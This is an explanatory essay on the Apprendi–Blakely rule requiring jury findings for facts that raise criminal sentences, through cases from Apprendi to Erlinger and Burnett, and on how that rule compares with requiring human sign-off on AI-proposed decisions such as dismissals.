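# The Apprendi–Blakely jury rule as a model for human sign-off on AI decisions

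## What do the jury rule and a human sign-off rule each require?

The Apprendi rule is a rule of American constitutional law named after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000). Roughly, it bars a judge from using a fact the jury never found to punish a defendant beyond what the jury's verdict allows. Under human sign-off, a newer and looser idea, an AI system may propose a decision, but the decision has no effect until a person approves it. Requirements of this general kind are now common. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, called human oversight a centrepiece of worldwide efforts to regulate government algorithms.

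Both rules require someone to act before a severe outcome can occur. The required act differs a good deal between them, and the difference is hard to see without knowing how an American criminal case works.

### Who does what in a criminal case

A prosecutor, a lawyer for the government, brings the case and has to prove it. In federal court, the prosecutor usually begins by showing evidence to a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether there is enough of it to put the defendant on trial. If the defendant then pleads not guilty, a separate trial jury of twelve hears the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Criminal Case*, the judge tells the jurors what the law is, the jurors determine the facts, and the judge alone decides the sentence. Jurors may not consider the likely sentence.

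The jury gives a separate verdict of guilty or not guilty on each charge. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Erlinger v. United States* (2024) repeats that a guilty verdict must be unanimous. If the jurors cannot agree, the judge can declare a mistrial, and the prosecutor may or may not try the case again. The California Courts' *Criminal trial overview* explains that a verdict of not guilty means the prosecutor did not convince the jurors. It does not mean that they think the defendant is innocent.

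Most cases never reach a jury. More than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty, according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, which means they admit the crime in court and have no trial. They often do so under a plea bargain, in which the prosecutor drops some charges or recommends a lenient sentence. A defendant can also give up only the jury and have a bench trial, in which the judge decides the facts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary*.

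Sentencing comes afterwards, often at a later hearing. For most crimes the legislature has set a range of years, and the judge picks a sentence within it. Besides the trial evidence, the judge can use a report that the court's probation office writes before the hearing and information that the lawyers on both sides add. Some of this will count against the defendant. An aggravating fact is one about the crime or the offender that the law treats as a reason for a heavier sentence, such as the use of a gun or deliberate cruelty to the victim. A mitigating fact is a reason for a lighter one.

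### How sure the fact-finder has to be

American courts require different levels of certainty about disputed facts for different purposes. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defendant does not have to prove anything. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western states to read to juries, describes this standard as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced". The prosecutor does not have to remove every possible doubt, and a doubt based purely on speculation does not count.

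Civil cases, such as a suit over a broken contract, mostly use a lower standard called preponderance of the evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a party meets this standard by persuading the jury that a claim is "more probably true than not true", meaning more than 50% likely.

Suppose one witness testifies that a burglar carried a gun, but the light was poor and the object might have been a torch. The jurors think it was somewhat more likely to be a gun. That would be enough to prove the gun in a civil suit, but in a criminal trial the same jurors, holding the same view of the same evidence, would have to treat it as unproved.

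The Supreme Court in *Apprendi* gave the usual reason for the higher standard. A conviction brings loss of liberty and stigma, and the law should make it hard to impose either by mistake. The Court applied the same reasoning to sentencing. If a further fact adds years to the sentence and increases the stigma, the defendant needs as much protection when the prosecutor tries to prove that fact as during the trial itself.

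Before *Apprendi*, a defendant could lose both protections at once, because a judge could find facts in place of the jury and apply a lower standard of proof. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), objected to sentences being sharply increased based on facts "extracted after trial from a report compiled by a probation officer". The judge needed only to think that the officer was more likely right than wrong.

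### The Apprendi rule in two sentences

A jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the penalty above the statutory maximum, unless the defendant admits the fact or waives the right. The statutory maximum is the highest sentence a judge may impose based only on the facts in the verdict or plea.

The second sentence, from *Blakely*, is easy to misread because "statutory maximum" sounds like the largest number printed in the statute. Scalia used burglary to show the difference. In one hypothetical state, the penalty for burglary is 10 to 40 years, at the judge's choice. Every burglar there risks 40 years, so a judge who believes that the burglar carried a gun may give all 40 for that reason, without a jury finding that he did. In a second state, the penalty is 10 years, with another 30 for using a gun. An unarmed burglar there has a legal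 right to a sentence of no more than 10 years, so a jury has to find that the burglar used a gun before the judge can go higher.

The gun and the longest possible sentence are the same in both states. The only difference is whether the burglar had a legal claim to the shorter sentence. That difference can seem slight, and the dissenting justices in *Apprendi* called the rule a "meaningless formalism". The majority's answer was partly political. A legislature that wants judges to be able to give every burglar 40 years must openly expose every burglar to 40 years, and voters may not like it.

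The rule also applies only to facts that increase the permitted punishment. Judges keep their discretion inside the range, and they may find facts themselves to lower a sentence. *Apprendi* gives the example of a murderer who can escape the maximum by showing that he is a war veteran. A judge can decide whether he is one, because the jury's verdict already permits the full sentence. *Erlinger* confirmed in 2024 that legislatures may let judges reduce sentences in this way. It also restated that facts that raise a minimum sentence need a jury and that the exception for prior convictions is narrow.

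### Human sign-off

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company uses an AI system to compare door-badge records with the hours its workers claim. The system flags a worker who claimed eleven more hours than her badge records show, and it drafts a proposal to dismiss her for dishonesty. Company policy requires a manager to approve any dismissal. The manager opens a screen showing the worker's name, the proposal, a two-line summary and two buttons. Pressing "approve" sends the dismissal letter, and without that approval the worker keeps her job.

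That is a complete example of human sign-off. It is stricter than letting the system act by itself while a person watches and can step in, because nothing happens without the manager's approval. But the manager does not have to look at the badge records or ask the worker for her side, and no standard of proof applies. A company or a legislature can add such duties, but sign-off alone does not include them. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", but those words alone do not settle how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

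Aziz Huq, a law professor who quotes that provision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that such rights are better understood as being about when people are involved than whether they are. This seems right, because people design these systems and choose what goes into them, so there is always some human involvement. Human sign-off puts a person at the end, after the system has reached its conclusion.

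The trouble with that position is that the manager reads the answer before the evidence, and may not read the evidence at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks what must be true of the human for the safeguard to be real. Among other remedies, it suggests making reviewers form a judgment before they see the recommendation and record a reason whether they agree or disagree. Green had already objected that oversight policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people are able to do the overseeing.

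### Finding, approving and using discretion

"Decide" can refer to at least three things the manager might be doing, and any comparison with a jury depends on distinguishing them.

The manager might find a fact, such as whether the worker claimed hours she did not work. That question has a true answer whatever the company would prefer, and evidence can help answer it. For example, the badge reader at the loading dock might have been broken for a week. A manager who checks and concludes that the reader was working has made an independent finding, which is a conclusion reached from the evidence rather than by agreeing with one already supplied.

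The manager might instead approve an action, which here means giving permission for the dismissal to go ahead. The manager can do that without holding any view about the badge reader. The approval is just as effective if the manager trusts the system or is rushing through forty dismissals.

Using discretion is different again. If the worker did pad her hours, the company could dismiss, suspend or warn her, and the manager has to weigh her nine years of good service against the dishonesty. Two sensible managers could reach different decisions without either having made a mistake.

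A person who presses the button may have done all of this or only given permission, and the company's log will look the same either way. The main weakness of requiring only a sign-off is that a log showing an approval for every dismissal is no evidence that anyone found a fact.

In criminal courts, jurors find facts, and judges use discretion within the limits those facts allow. Under the sentencing law in *Blakely*, a judge who found an aggravating fact still had to decide whether it was a compelling reason for a longer sentence, and the state could point to that decision as an exercise of judgment. The Court held that this made no difference, because the judge could not weigh the aggravating fact without first finding it, and the verdict did not contain it. The same division in the warehouse would let the manager choose between dismissal and a warning only after someone else had established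 that the hours were false.

A jury's job has little to do with approving the punishment. Jurors are not asked whether they approve of a 40-year sentence, and they are not supposed to consider it. In practice, though, some juries have used their findings to withhold approval. *Apprendi* notes that English juries sometimes convicted people of a lesser crime than the evidence showed because they thought the punishment for the more serious one too harsh. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury".

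### Why anyone would compare them

The two rules invite comparison because both make a severe outcome depend on people outside the body that wants to act. The state cannot impose the longer sentence until twelve citizens agree on a fact, and an AI system's proposal cannot take effect until a person approves it. In *Blakely*, Scalia called the jury a "circuitbreaker" in the state's machinery of justice, and people who favour human sign-off hope the manager who gives it will play a similar role.

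Huq argues in passing that if the jury right stops a judge from taking the jury's place, it should also stop a machine from doing so. This argument covers only the jury's own role. His article does not rest on whether the jury rule is also a good pattern for human checks elsewhere, such as in dismissals or benefit claims. He ends up doubting that there is a general case for a right to a human decision, and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

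The manager is outside the AI system but works for the company that would be dismissing the worker, whereas jurors do not work for the prosecutor. *Blakely* closes by contrasting twelve of the defendant's "equals and neighbours" with "a lone employee of the State", and the manager seems much closer to the lone employee.

The two rules also apply at different points. A jury finding is necessary only when the sentence would exceed the limit set by the verdict, and below that limit the judge needs no further approval. A plain sign-off rule has no such limit, so it covers every dismissal the system proposes, obvious or doubtful, and the same manager may see all of them.

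Finally, the jury right belongs to the defendant, who can insist on it or give it up. The sign-off rule instead requires the company to get a manager's approval. Unless another law allows it, the warehouse worker can't waive that requirement or demand that the manager look at the badge records. She may never learn that a machine recommended her dismissal.

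## Which facts must a jury find before a sentence can go up?

Most of the big cases on the Apprendi rule since 2000 have turned on where the limit set by the verdict lies. Anyone who knows the sentencing law that applies can check a sentence in four steps:

1. Work out the highest sentence the judge could have given on the verdict or guilty plea alone.
2. Check whether the actual sentence is higher.
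3. If it is, identify the fact that made the higher sentence lawful.
4. Ask who found that fact, and how sure they had to be.

A sentence usually breaks the Apprendi rule if a judge, rather than a jury, found a fact that raised it above the maximum the jury's verdict allows. The main exceptions are for prior convictions and facts the defendant admitted. Identifying that maximum is the main difficulty, because it is often lower than the highest sentence listed in the statute.

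### Apprendi's hate motive

In December 1994, Charles Apprendi fired several bullets into the home of a Black family who had recently moved into an all-white neighbourhood in Vineland, New Jersey. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, he told the police that he did not want the family there because of their race, but later retracted the statement. He pleaded guilty to two counts of possessing a gun for an unlawful purpose and one of possessing a bomb, and none of the charges mentioned race.

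Each gun count carried 5 to 10 years. A separate hate crime law raised the range to 10 to 20 years if the judge found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the defendant meant to intimidate people because of their race. At a hearing on this question, Apprendi called a psychologist and seven character witnesses, and testified that he had been drinking and was not biased. The judge believed the police officer's account instead and gave Apprendi 12 years on the count for that morning's shooting.

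Apprendi pleaded guilty to a count that carried at most 10 years, but he got 12. State law allowed the extra two years because a judge had found, using the civil standard of proof, that his motive was racist. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that increasing the sentence this way was unconstitutional.

New Jersey argued that the judge could have reached 12 years by making Apprendi serve his sentences on the two gun counts one after the other. The Court replied that the limit on this count was 10 years and the other counts were irrelevant. The state also argued that motive was a "sentencing factor" and not an element of the crime (a fact the prosecutor must prove to get a conviction). The Court did not think the label mattered. It asked whether the finding exposed the defendant to more punishment than the verdict authorised, and this one had doubled the maximum and turned the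 old maximum of 10 years into the new minimum. If the label decided the question, a legislature could avoid juries by moving a fact from the definition of the crime to the chapter on sentencing.

### Ring's death sentence

Two years later, in *Ring v. Arizona*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the death penalty. An Arizona jury had convicted Timothy Ring of felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained that a trial judge sitting alone then decided whether the aggravating facts needed for a death sentence were present. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, the judge relied on an accomplice's testimony at the sentencing hearing to find that Ring was the actual killer. The judge then found two aggravating facts, including that Ring had committed the crime for money.

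The jury's verdict alone allowed a maximum sentence of life in prison for Ring, although Arizona's statute listed death as the maximum penalty for first-degree murder. A reader who stopped at step 2 could therefore miss the problem. As the U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *Hurst v. Florida* (2016), a death sentence was not available until the judge, acting without the jury, had found one or more aggravating facts. The Court had struck down Arizona's procedure in Ring's case by a vote of seven to two.

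### Why Blakely's maximum was 53 months

In 1998, after his wife had filed for divorce, Ralph Blakely bound her with duct tape, forced her at knifepoint into a wooden box in the back of his pickup truck and drove her from Washington State to Montana. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree kidnapping but let him plead guilty to second-degree kidnapping with a firearm.

Two limits applied to that crime. One statute capped sentences for a felony of its class at 10 years (120 months). Another set a presumptive range of 49 to 53 months for someone with Blakely's record, which bound the judge unless a further fact was found. The judge could go above 53 months only for "substantial and compelling reasons". The prosecutor recommended a sentence inside the range. After hearing Blakely's wife describe the kidnapping, the judge gave him 90 months for acting with deliberate cruelty, which state law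 listed as an aggravating fact. When Blakely objected, the judge held a three-day hearing without a jury, wrote 32 findings of fact and kept the sentence at 90 months.

The U.S. Supreme Court, again by five to four, rejected Washington's argument that the sentence was valid because 90 months is less than 120. The Court considered what sentence the judge could have given on the plea alone. Washington law let a judge exceed the range only for a reason the range did not already account for, and the range already accounted for the kidnapping and the gun. An appeals court would have reversed a 90-month sentence based only on those facts. Any sentence above 53 months therefore required an additional fact, and 120 months was the most the judge could give after finding one, as 20 years was in *Apprendi* and death was in *Ring*.

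The state also argued that its list of aggravating facts was only illustrative, so the judge did not need to find any particular one. The Court said this made no difference. Whether a judge must find one named fact, one fact from a list or any aggravating fact, the jury's verdict alone does not authorize the higher sentence.

The size of the increase doesn't matter either. Washington's courts had upheld a 15-year sentence where the top of the range was one year, and a four-year sentence where it was three months. Scalia asked whether either sentence went too far, and said that legal analysis could not supply an answer. Under the Apprendi rule, courts don't have to answer that question, because even one extra month requires a jury finding.

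### What judges may still do inside the range

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Blakely*, pointed out that defendants could predict their sentences much better under the system the Court found unconstitutional than under the earlier, constitutional one. Before 1981, a Washington judge could give someone convicted of Blakely's class of felony anything from probation to 10 years, with almost no guidance. Sentences for similar crimes varied widely, and some of the differences correlated with race. The legislature responded by adding the presumptive ranges, without changing the 10-year limit or redefining any crimes.

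She was right about the test's effect. Suppose Blakely had committed the same crime under the pre-1981 law, and the judge had given him 90 months entirely because of his cruelty. The verdict would have allowed up to 120 months, so the check would end at step 2. Nobody would need to ask a jury about the cruelty or prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

Scalia answered O'Connor by comparing Washington's sentencing systems to his two burglary laws. The old system resembled the law that exposes every burglar to 40 years, and the reformed system resembled the law that adds 30 years for a gun. The Court cited *Williams v. New York* (1949) as an extreme example. The judge in that case used information from outside the trial to sentence a man to death, and state law would have let him impose death while "giving no reason at all".

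This is consistent, but it has the uncomfortable result that a state that gives judges broad discretion needs fewer jury findings than one that tells them which facts to consider and how much those facts count. The rule protects whatever limit the legislature sets, so it does little for a defendant when the only limit is very high.

### When a fact raises the minimum

The four steps above don't cover a kind of case the Court decided in 2013. A federal law set a sentence of five years to life for using or carrying a gun in a violent crime. If the defendant brandished the gun (roughly, displayed it to intimidate someone), the minimum rose to seven years. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, a jury convicted Allen Alleyne of the basic offence. A judge then found it more likely than not that the gun had been brandished, and sentenced him to seven years.

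Seven years is well below life, so the sentence passes at step 2. The judge could have chosen seven years without finding anything about brandishing, but the finding ruled out five or six. In 2002, the Court had held that judges could find facts of this kind. It overruled that decision in *Alleyne v. United States* (2013). In the passage reproduced by Indiana Courts (2013), the Court reasons that brandishing was an element because it increased the penalty Alleyne faced. The test therefore needs a second half, which is to work out the lowest sentence that the verdict allows and check whether a judge's finding raised it.

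Paul Erlinger's case shows how a higher minimum can force a judge to give a longer sentence than the judge thinks fair. Erlinger pleaded guilty in federal court to having a gun after a felony conviction, a crime that ordinarily carried no more than 10 years. The Armed Career Criminal Act changes the range to 15 years to life for someone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes committed on different occasions. The judge thought five years would be fair, since Erlinger had found steady work, started a family and stayed off drugs. But the judge also found it more likely than not that the Act applied, and so had "no power" to go below 15.

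Two of the convictions behind that sentence later turned out not to qualify, so prosecutors relied on different ones. These were for burglaries Erlinger had committed at 18, about 26 years before the gun charge, when he broke into a pizza shop, a sporting goods shop and two restaurants within a few days. He argued that the burglaries were one criminal episode and asked for a jury to decide. The judge refused, found that they had happened on separate occasions and imposed 15 years again, while calling the sentence excessive.

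By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the government agreed with Erlinger, so the justices appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. They ruled for Erlinger by six to three in June 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said the case was almost identical to *Apprendi* and *Alleyne*. The judge's finding had raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to life and the minimum from nothing to 15 years.

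Under an earlier ruling, whether crimes took place on one occasion depends on how close together they were in time and place, and whether they shared a purpose. Gorsuch did not say how a jury should answer that question for Erlinger's burglaries, and a jury might find several occasions or only one.

### The exception for prior convictions

*Erlinger* was a hard case for some justices because judges may find that a defendant has a prior conviction, even when the conviction raises the maximum sentence. This exception comes from *Almendarez-Torres v. United States* (1998), decided two years before *Apprendi*. Hugo Almendarez-Torres had returned to the United States after being deported. The maximum sentence for that crime was normally two years, but it was 20 for someone deported after an aggravated felony conviction. He admitted to three such convictions, and the Court allowed the higher maximum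 even though the charge had not mentioned them.

One can reasonably argue that earlier convictions should be treated differently, because the defendant has already had the chance to make the prosecutor prove the crime to a jury, and a conviction is usually easy to verify. An allegation of hate motive or deliberate cruelty has not been through that process. Still, the U.S. Supreme Court admitted in *Apprendi* that *Almendarez-Torres* was arguably wrong, and kept it as a narrow exception partly because nobody in the case had asked to overturn it.

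The lawyer defending Erlinger's sentence argued for a wider exception. He said a judge who can look up a conviction can also look up the date and place of the crime, which will often show whether two crimes happened on separate occasions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent took a similar view. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument and limited the judge to deciding "what crime, with what elements, the defendant was convicted of". Gorsuch added that old court records can be wrong about details, especially those nobody had reason to dispute at the time. For example, a man pleading guilty to burglary has little reason to correct the recorded time of the crime.

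The exception for prior convictions may not last. Justice Clarence Thomas, whose vote was essential to the *Almendarez-Torres* majority in 1998, now wants the Court to overrule that decision. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, by contrast, argued in her *Erlinger* dissent that *Apprendi* itself was wrong.

### Admitted facts, and sentences for several crimes

In *Blakely*, the defendant's use of a gun added 36 months to the sentencing range for his kidnapping, raising it from 13 to 17 months to 49 to 53 months, although no jury found that he had a gun. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted to the gun but not to deliberate cruelty, so the U.S. Supreme Court counted the gun, but not the cruelty, towards the 53-month maximum.

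The rule also applies to one crime at a time. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oregon v. Ice* (2009), a jury had convicted Thomas Ice of six crimes for twice entering a flat and sexually assaulting a child. Oregon law said that sentences for several crimes should run at the same time unless the judge found certain facts, such as that the crimes did not belong to a single course of conduct. The judge made the findings and ordered some of the sentences to run one after another, for a total of 340 months. The total would have been 90 months if all the sentences had run together.

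This is hard to distinguish from *Blakely* if all that matters is the defendant's legal right to a shorter time in prison. Ice made that argument and lost five to four. Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that judges in England and the early American states had always decided without juries whether sentences would run together, so Oregon took nothing away from juries by asking judges to find some facts first. She also thought states should have room to design their own systems. Scalia, who had written *Blakely*, was among the dissenters.

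When a case involves something other than the sentence for a single crime, the Court may go beyond the four steps and also ask whether juries traditionally had any say over it.

### When a missing finding makes no difference

A defendant can show that a judge broke the rule and still be left with the same sentence. Arturo Recuenco threatened his wife with a handgun. His jury was asked on a form whether he had a "deadly weapon" and answered yes. Washington law added one year to a sentence for a deadly weapon and three for a firearm. The judge decided that the weapon was a firearm and sentenced Recuenco to 39 months in total, though the jury's answer supported only 15.

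In *Washington v. Recuenco* (2006), the state conceded that the jury should have decided whether the weapon was a firearm. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a missing jury finding does not automatically cancel the sentence, as a biased judge or a trial with no defence lawyer would. An appeals court can ask whether the error was harmless, for instance because the same jury would have found that the weapon was a firearm if asked. The case went back to the state court, where Recuenco could still argue that the error had harmed him.

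The same issue arose in *Erlinger*. When the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote separately that the lower court should consider whether the error was harmless.

Harmless-error review weakens the rule somewhat, because a court predicts what a jury would have found when the jury was supposed to find it. Anyone who copies the rule for AI systems will face the same choice when a decision goes ahead without the required human finding. They can cancel the decision automatically, or let it stand if a human would obviously have made the finding.

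### Prison after prison: Burnett

Most people convicted in federal court have a period of supervised release after prison, when they live in the community under conditions. If a judge finds by a preponderance of the evidence that they broke a condition, the judge can send them back to prison without a jury. This creates a problem for step 2 when the original and new prison terms together exceed the maximum for the original crime.

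That happened to Jaron Burnett, who had pleaded guilty to a federal crime with a maximum of 120 months. Gorsuch (2026), in *Burnett v. United States*, set out the arithmetic:

| Reason for the prison term | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original crime | 105 | 105 |
| First violation of supervised release | 13 | 118 |
| Later violations | 14 | 132 |

Burnett wanted a jury only for the facts that would take him past 120 months in prison, not for every alleged violation. He accepted that a judge could keep sending him back until he reached that total, so on his theory the judge could have added two more months without a jury. The trial judge and the appeals court both rejected his argument, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

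Gorsuch was the only justice to publish a dissent. He accepted that few people will be in Burnett's position, but thought the stakes were high for those who are. Some federal defendants stay on supervised release for decades or for life. Under the appeals court's ruling, they could be sent back to prison repeatedly, for a total longer than the maximum sentence for their only crime, without a jury hearing the accusations.

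Whether he is right depends on what counts as the sentence. The 14-month term alone is far below the 120-month maximum. But Burnett had one conviction and one maximum, so adding up his terms seems more natural. *Ice*, which might seem to support looking at each term separately, involved several crimes, each with its own maximum. The Supreme Court declined to hear Burnett's case, which leaves his sentence in place without deciding the question. Gorsuch hopes the Court will soon take a similar case.

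### Do juries have to decide restitution?

Restitution is money that a court orders an offender to pay to the victim. The Apprendi rule might apply to the facts that determine the amount if restitution is part of the punishment, but it does not obviously apply if restitution only settles a debt.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026) partly answered this question, though the case was about something else. Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank in 1995. The next year, Congress passed the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act, and a judge sentenced him to prison and, under the Act, to pay $7,567.25 in restitution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), his duty to pay would have ended in 2016 under the older law, but the new Act extended it to 20 years after his release from prison. In 2023, the year after his release, he received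 notice that he owed $13,476 with interest.

Ellingburg relied on the Ex Post Facto Clause, which bars Congress from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. The clause covers only punishment, and the appeals court had ruled that restitution under the Act was not punishment. In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Act calls restitution a penalty, and a judge can order it only when sentencing a convicted defendant. The government, not the victim, is the opposing party at sentencing, and a defendant who fails to pay can be imprisoned. The Act also aims to compensate victims, but the justices said it was enough that Congress meant to punish as well.

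The ruling does not mention juries, and it covers only this Act and this clause. Ellingburg himself may still lose, because the lower court can now consider, as the Congressional Research Service notes, whether extra time to collect a debt really increases the punishment. *Supreme Court Holds That Restitution Is a Criminal Penalty*, from the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, nevertheless says in its headline that the decision portends new constitutional arguments, and a claim to a jury is an obvious candidate.

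In *Rimlawi v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to hear three defendants who objected that a judge had found the facts behind their restitution orders. Gorsuch (2025) dissented, pointing out that since *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), juries have had to find facts that increase a criminal fine. He found it hard to see why restitution should be different, and cited evidence that juries found the facts behind restitution when the Constitution was new. Iowa's highest court had already held in 2022 that restitution must rest on jury findings.

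The U.S. Supreme Court did warn in *Ice* against extending the Apprendi rule to fines and restitution, among other things. But that warning was not needed to decide the case, and the Court disregarded the part about fines three years later.

A more serious difficulty comes at step 1. Suppose a jury convicts someone of fraud without deciding how much the victims lost. Since the Act ties restitution to the loss, one reading is that the verdict already authorises repayment of the full loss, whatever it is, and the judge only calculates it. Another is that the verdict authorises no particular payment until somebody finds the amount. The second reading fits *Blakely* better, because the maximum there was what the judge could impose "without any additional findings". But the Supreme Court has not adopted it for restitution, and *Ellingburg* does not require lower courts to do so.

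### How far Erlinger might reach

Gorsuch wrote in *Erlinger* of requiring a unanimous jury to find "every fact essential to an offender's punishment", which could extend the rule much further. In his July 2025 column *Justice Neil Gorsuch’s “right to jury trial” revolution*, Rory Little suggests that defence lawyers could take this literally. A judge choosing between four and six years inside a lawful range relies on many facts, and a lawyer could call each of them essential. On that reading, judges would lose the freedom that *Apprendi* and *Blakely* expressly left them.

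The majority probably did not mean that. In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court said that it was deciding only the question about separate occasions, and that judges may not use their own findings to increase a defendant's exposure to punishment. Little reported that lower federal courts had so far applied the decision only to disputes like Erlinger's, although New York courts had read it more broadly in at least two cases.

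The U.S. Supreme Court is also considering how many jurors a felony case requires. Law360's *Justices To Hear Whether Felony Cases Require 12 Jurors* reports that the Court has agreed to hear the case of a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury convicted of felonies for practising with a suspended licence. The case, *Kian v. Florida*, was still pending on 9 November 2026, when the Court allowed the federal government to take part in the oral argument (*Order List*, 2026). A ruling for the chiropractor would not change which facts a jury must find, but prosecutors in states such as Florida would have to prove those facts to twelve jurors instead of six.

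## Why a jury and not a judge?

The judge who found that Ralph Blakely had acted with deliberate cruelty took some care over the finding. He heard from medical experts as well as the family, and he gave written reasons, which jurors do not have to do. If the weak standard of proof were the only problem, the U.S. Supreme Court could have told judges to find aggravating facts beyond a reasonable doubt. The Apprendi rule also requires a jury to find those facts, so defending it requires a reason to prefer twelve untrained people to a professional.

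The justices who made the rule did not all have the same reason. *Apprendi at 20* (Bibas 2021) describes an unlikely coalition in which Scalia and Thomas cared most about the Constitution's original meaning, while Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg cared more about fair procedure. Together, the justices and the scholars who study them give at least four accounts of what the jury is for: to keep the state in check, to get the facts right, to protect a defendant's right to a known maximum sentence, or to bring in the community's judgment.

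### Keeping the state in check

Scalia relied mainly on the first account. He called the jury right a "fundamental reservation of power" and said that juries give the people control over the courts, much as voting gives them the last word over the legislature and the executive. He cited a 1789 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that, if he had to choose, he would rather leave the people out of lawmaking than out of judging.

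Scalia's "circuitbreaker" remark comes from an argument about what happens if legislatures can label facts however they like. If a man committed a murder and made an illegal lane change as he drove away, a legislature could make the lane change the crime and the murder a "sentencing factor". The jury would convict him only of the lane change, and a judge would then sentence him for murder. Scalia argued that a jury can't stop the state from punishing someone for murder if it never gets to decide whether he committed one. O'Connor thought voters would prevent anything so absurd. Scalia answered that the Framers put the jury in the Constitution because they did not trust the government to decide the jury's role.

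The American colonists had some grounds for preferring juries to judges. As Rose (2026) recounts in *The Right to Trial by Jury*, Britain's Stamp Act of 1765 taxed newspapers, legal documents and much else in the colonies, and sent enforcement cases to admiralty courts, where a single judge decided them without a jury. John Adams attacked this arrangement, and the Declaration of Independence later listed the loss of jury trials among the colonists' grievances.

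Colonial judges served at the king's pleasure, but federal judges today have life tenure. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who also dissented in *Blakely*, complained of the majority's "faintly disguised distrust of judges" and pointed out that elected legislators had designed the sentencing system the majority was destroying. Gertner gives one reply in *Juries and Originalism*, which she wrote in 2010 when she was a federal trial judge. She cites the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar for the view that even a judge with life tenure could not adequately safeguard liberty, because the judge is still a permanent government official. One can hold this view without thinking that judges are corrupt, since a judge draws a government salary and sees defendants every week, whereas a juror hears only one case.

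Breyer raised the more awkward objection that the rule still allows wide sentencing ranges, which leave the jury little or no control over the length of the sentence. Scalia replied that the Sixth Amendment's jury right reserves a power to juries and does not otherwise limit judges. This answers the objection, but it also means the jury is a much weaker check than the "circuit breaker" rhetoric suggests.

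### Getting the facts right

The rule would be easier to defend if juries found facts more accurately than judges, but Scalia presented no evidence that they do. Citing Blackstone, he wrote that the Constitution and the common law do not accept that "judicial inquisition" discovers facts better than adversarial testing before a jury. That is an assumption of the law, and it doesn't show how often juries are right.

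But in *Schriro v. Summerlin*, decided the same day as *Blakely*, the Court held that *Ring* does not apply retroactively on habeas review, a way of challenging a sentence after the ordinary appeals are over. As O'Connor noted this holding in her *Blakely* dissent, prisoners whose cases had already ended could not use *Ring* to reopen death sentences that rested on a judge's findings. It would be hard to defend leaving those sentences in place if judges were plainly much worse than juries at finding aggravating facts.

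It is hard to measure whether judges or juries reach more accurate verdicts. Researchers could ask trial judges to write down their own verdicts before the jury returns and count how often the two match. But a mismatch would show only that judge and jury disagreed, because there is no independent record of which verdict was correct. They may disagree because the judge knows of evidence the jury was not allowed to hear, or because the judge requires less proof to convict.

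Some of what makes a jury trial reliable does not depend on the jury. A legislature could give the defendant a full hearing, with witnesses for both sides and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and still have a judge decide. Blakely got a full hearing, but the judge did not apply the reasonable-doubt standard.

Breyer doubted that an adversarial hearing was always the best way to find the truth. For more than a century, he wrote, judges, probation officers and parole boards had helped settle the facts that mattered for punishment, sometimes without an adversarial hearing. A probation officer may learn things that neither lawyer wants to bring up. Breyer wanted sentences to reflect what offenders had really done, and he worried that the rule would tie sentences to whatever prosecutors chose to charge and prove.

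O'Connor added that some facts emerge too late for the trial jury, as when a defendant obstructs the trial or testimony reveals that a drug dealer sold mainly to children. Other facts, such as earlier bad acts, might inflame jurors still deciding guilt. A state that wanted a jury to find those facts might have to hold a second trial.

These are strong objections if the purpose of the jury is accuracy. Scalia did not think the case depended on that. He wrote that the decision "cannot turn on whether or to what degree" jury trial harms efficiency or fairness. He conceded that one could argue for leaving criminal justice entirely to professionals, as many countries do, but he thought the Framers had settled the matter when they chose to limit state power by dividing authority between judge and jury. This may be right as a reading of the Constitution, but it doesn't help someone designing a system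 from scratch who wants to know whether juries make fewer mistakes.

### Fair warning and the right to a lower sentence

Scalia also complained that, before *Apprendi*, defendants' maximum sentences routinely grew from as little as five years to as much as life without any warning in the indictment or the plea. The U.S. Supreme Court presented the new rule as fairer on this point.

But Blakely had plenty of warning. O'Connor pointed out that he had been told in the charging document, in the plea agreement and at the plea hearing that he faced up to 10 years. Lawyers could also look up the scoring rules, the sentencing range and the alternatives on a single sheet.

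Her argument about notice seems stronger. Notice doesn't require a jury, because a prosecutor could include deliberate cruelty in the charge and then prove it to a judge. Scalia's stronger point was about legal entitlement. The unarmed burglar's right to the 10-year limit is worth less if an official of the state seeking a longer sentence also decides whether he was armed. The entitlement identifies which facts need protection, but the case for having a jury find them depends on the argument about distrust of state power.

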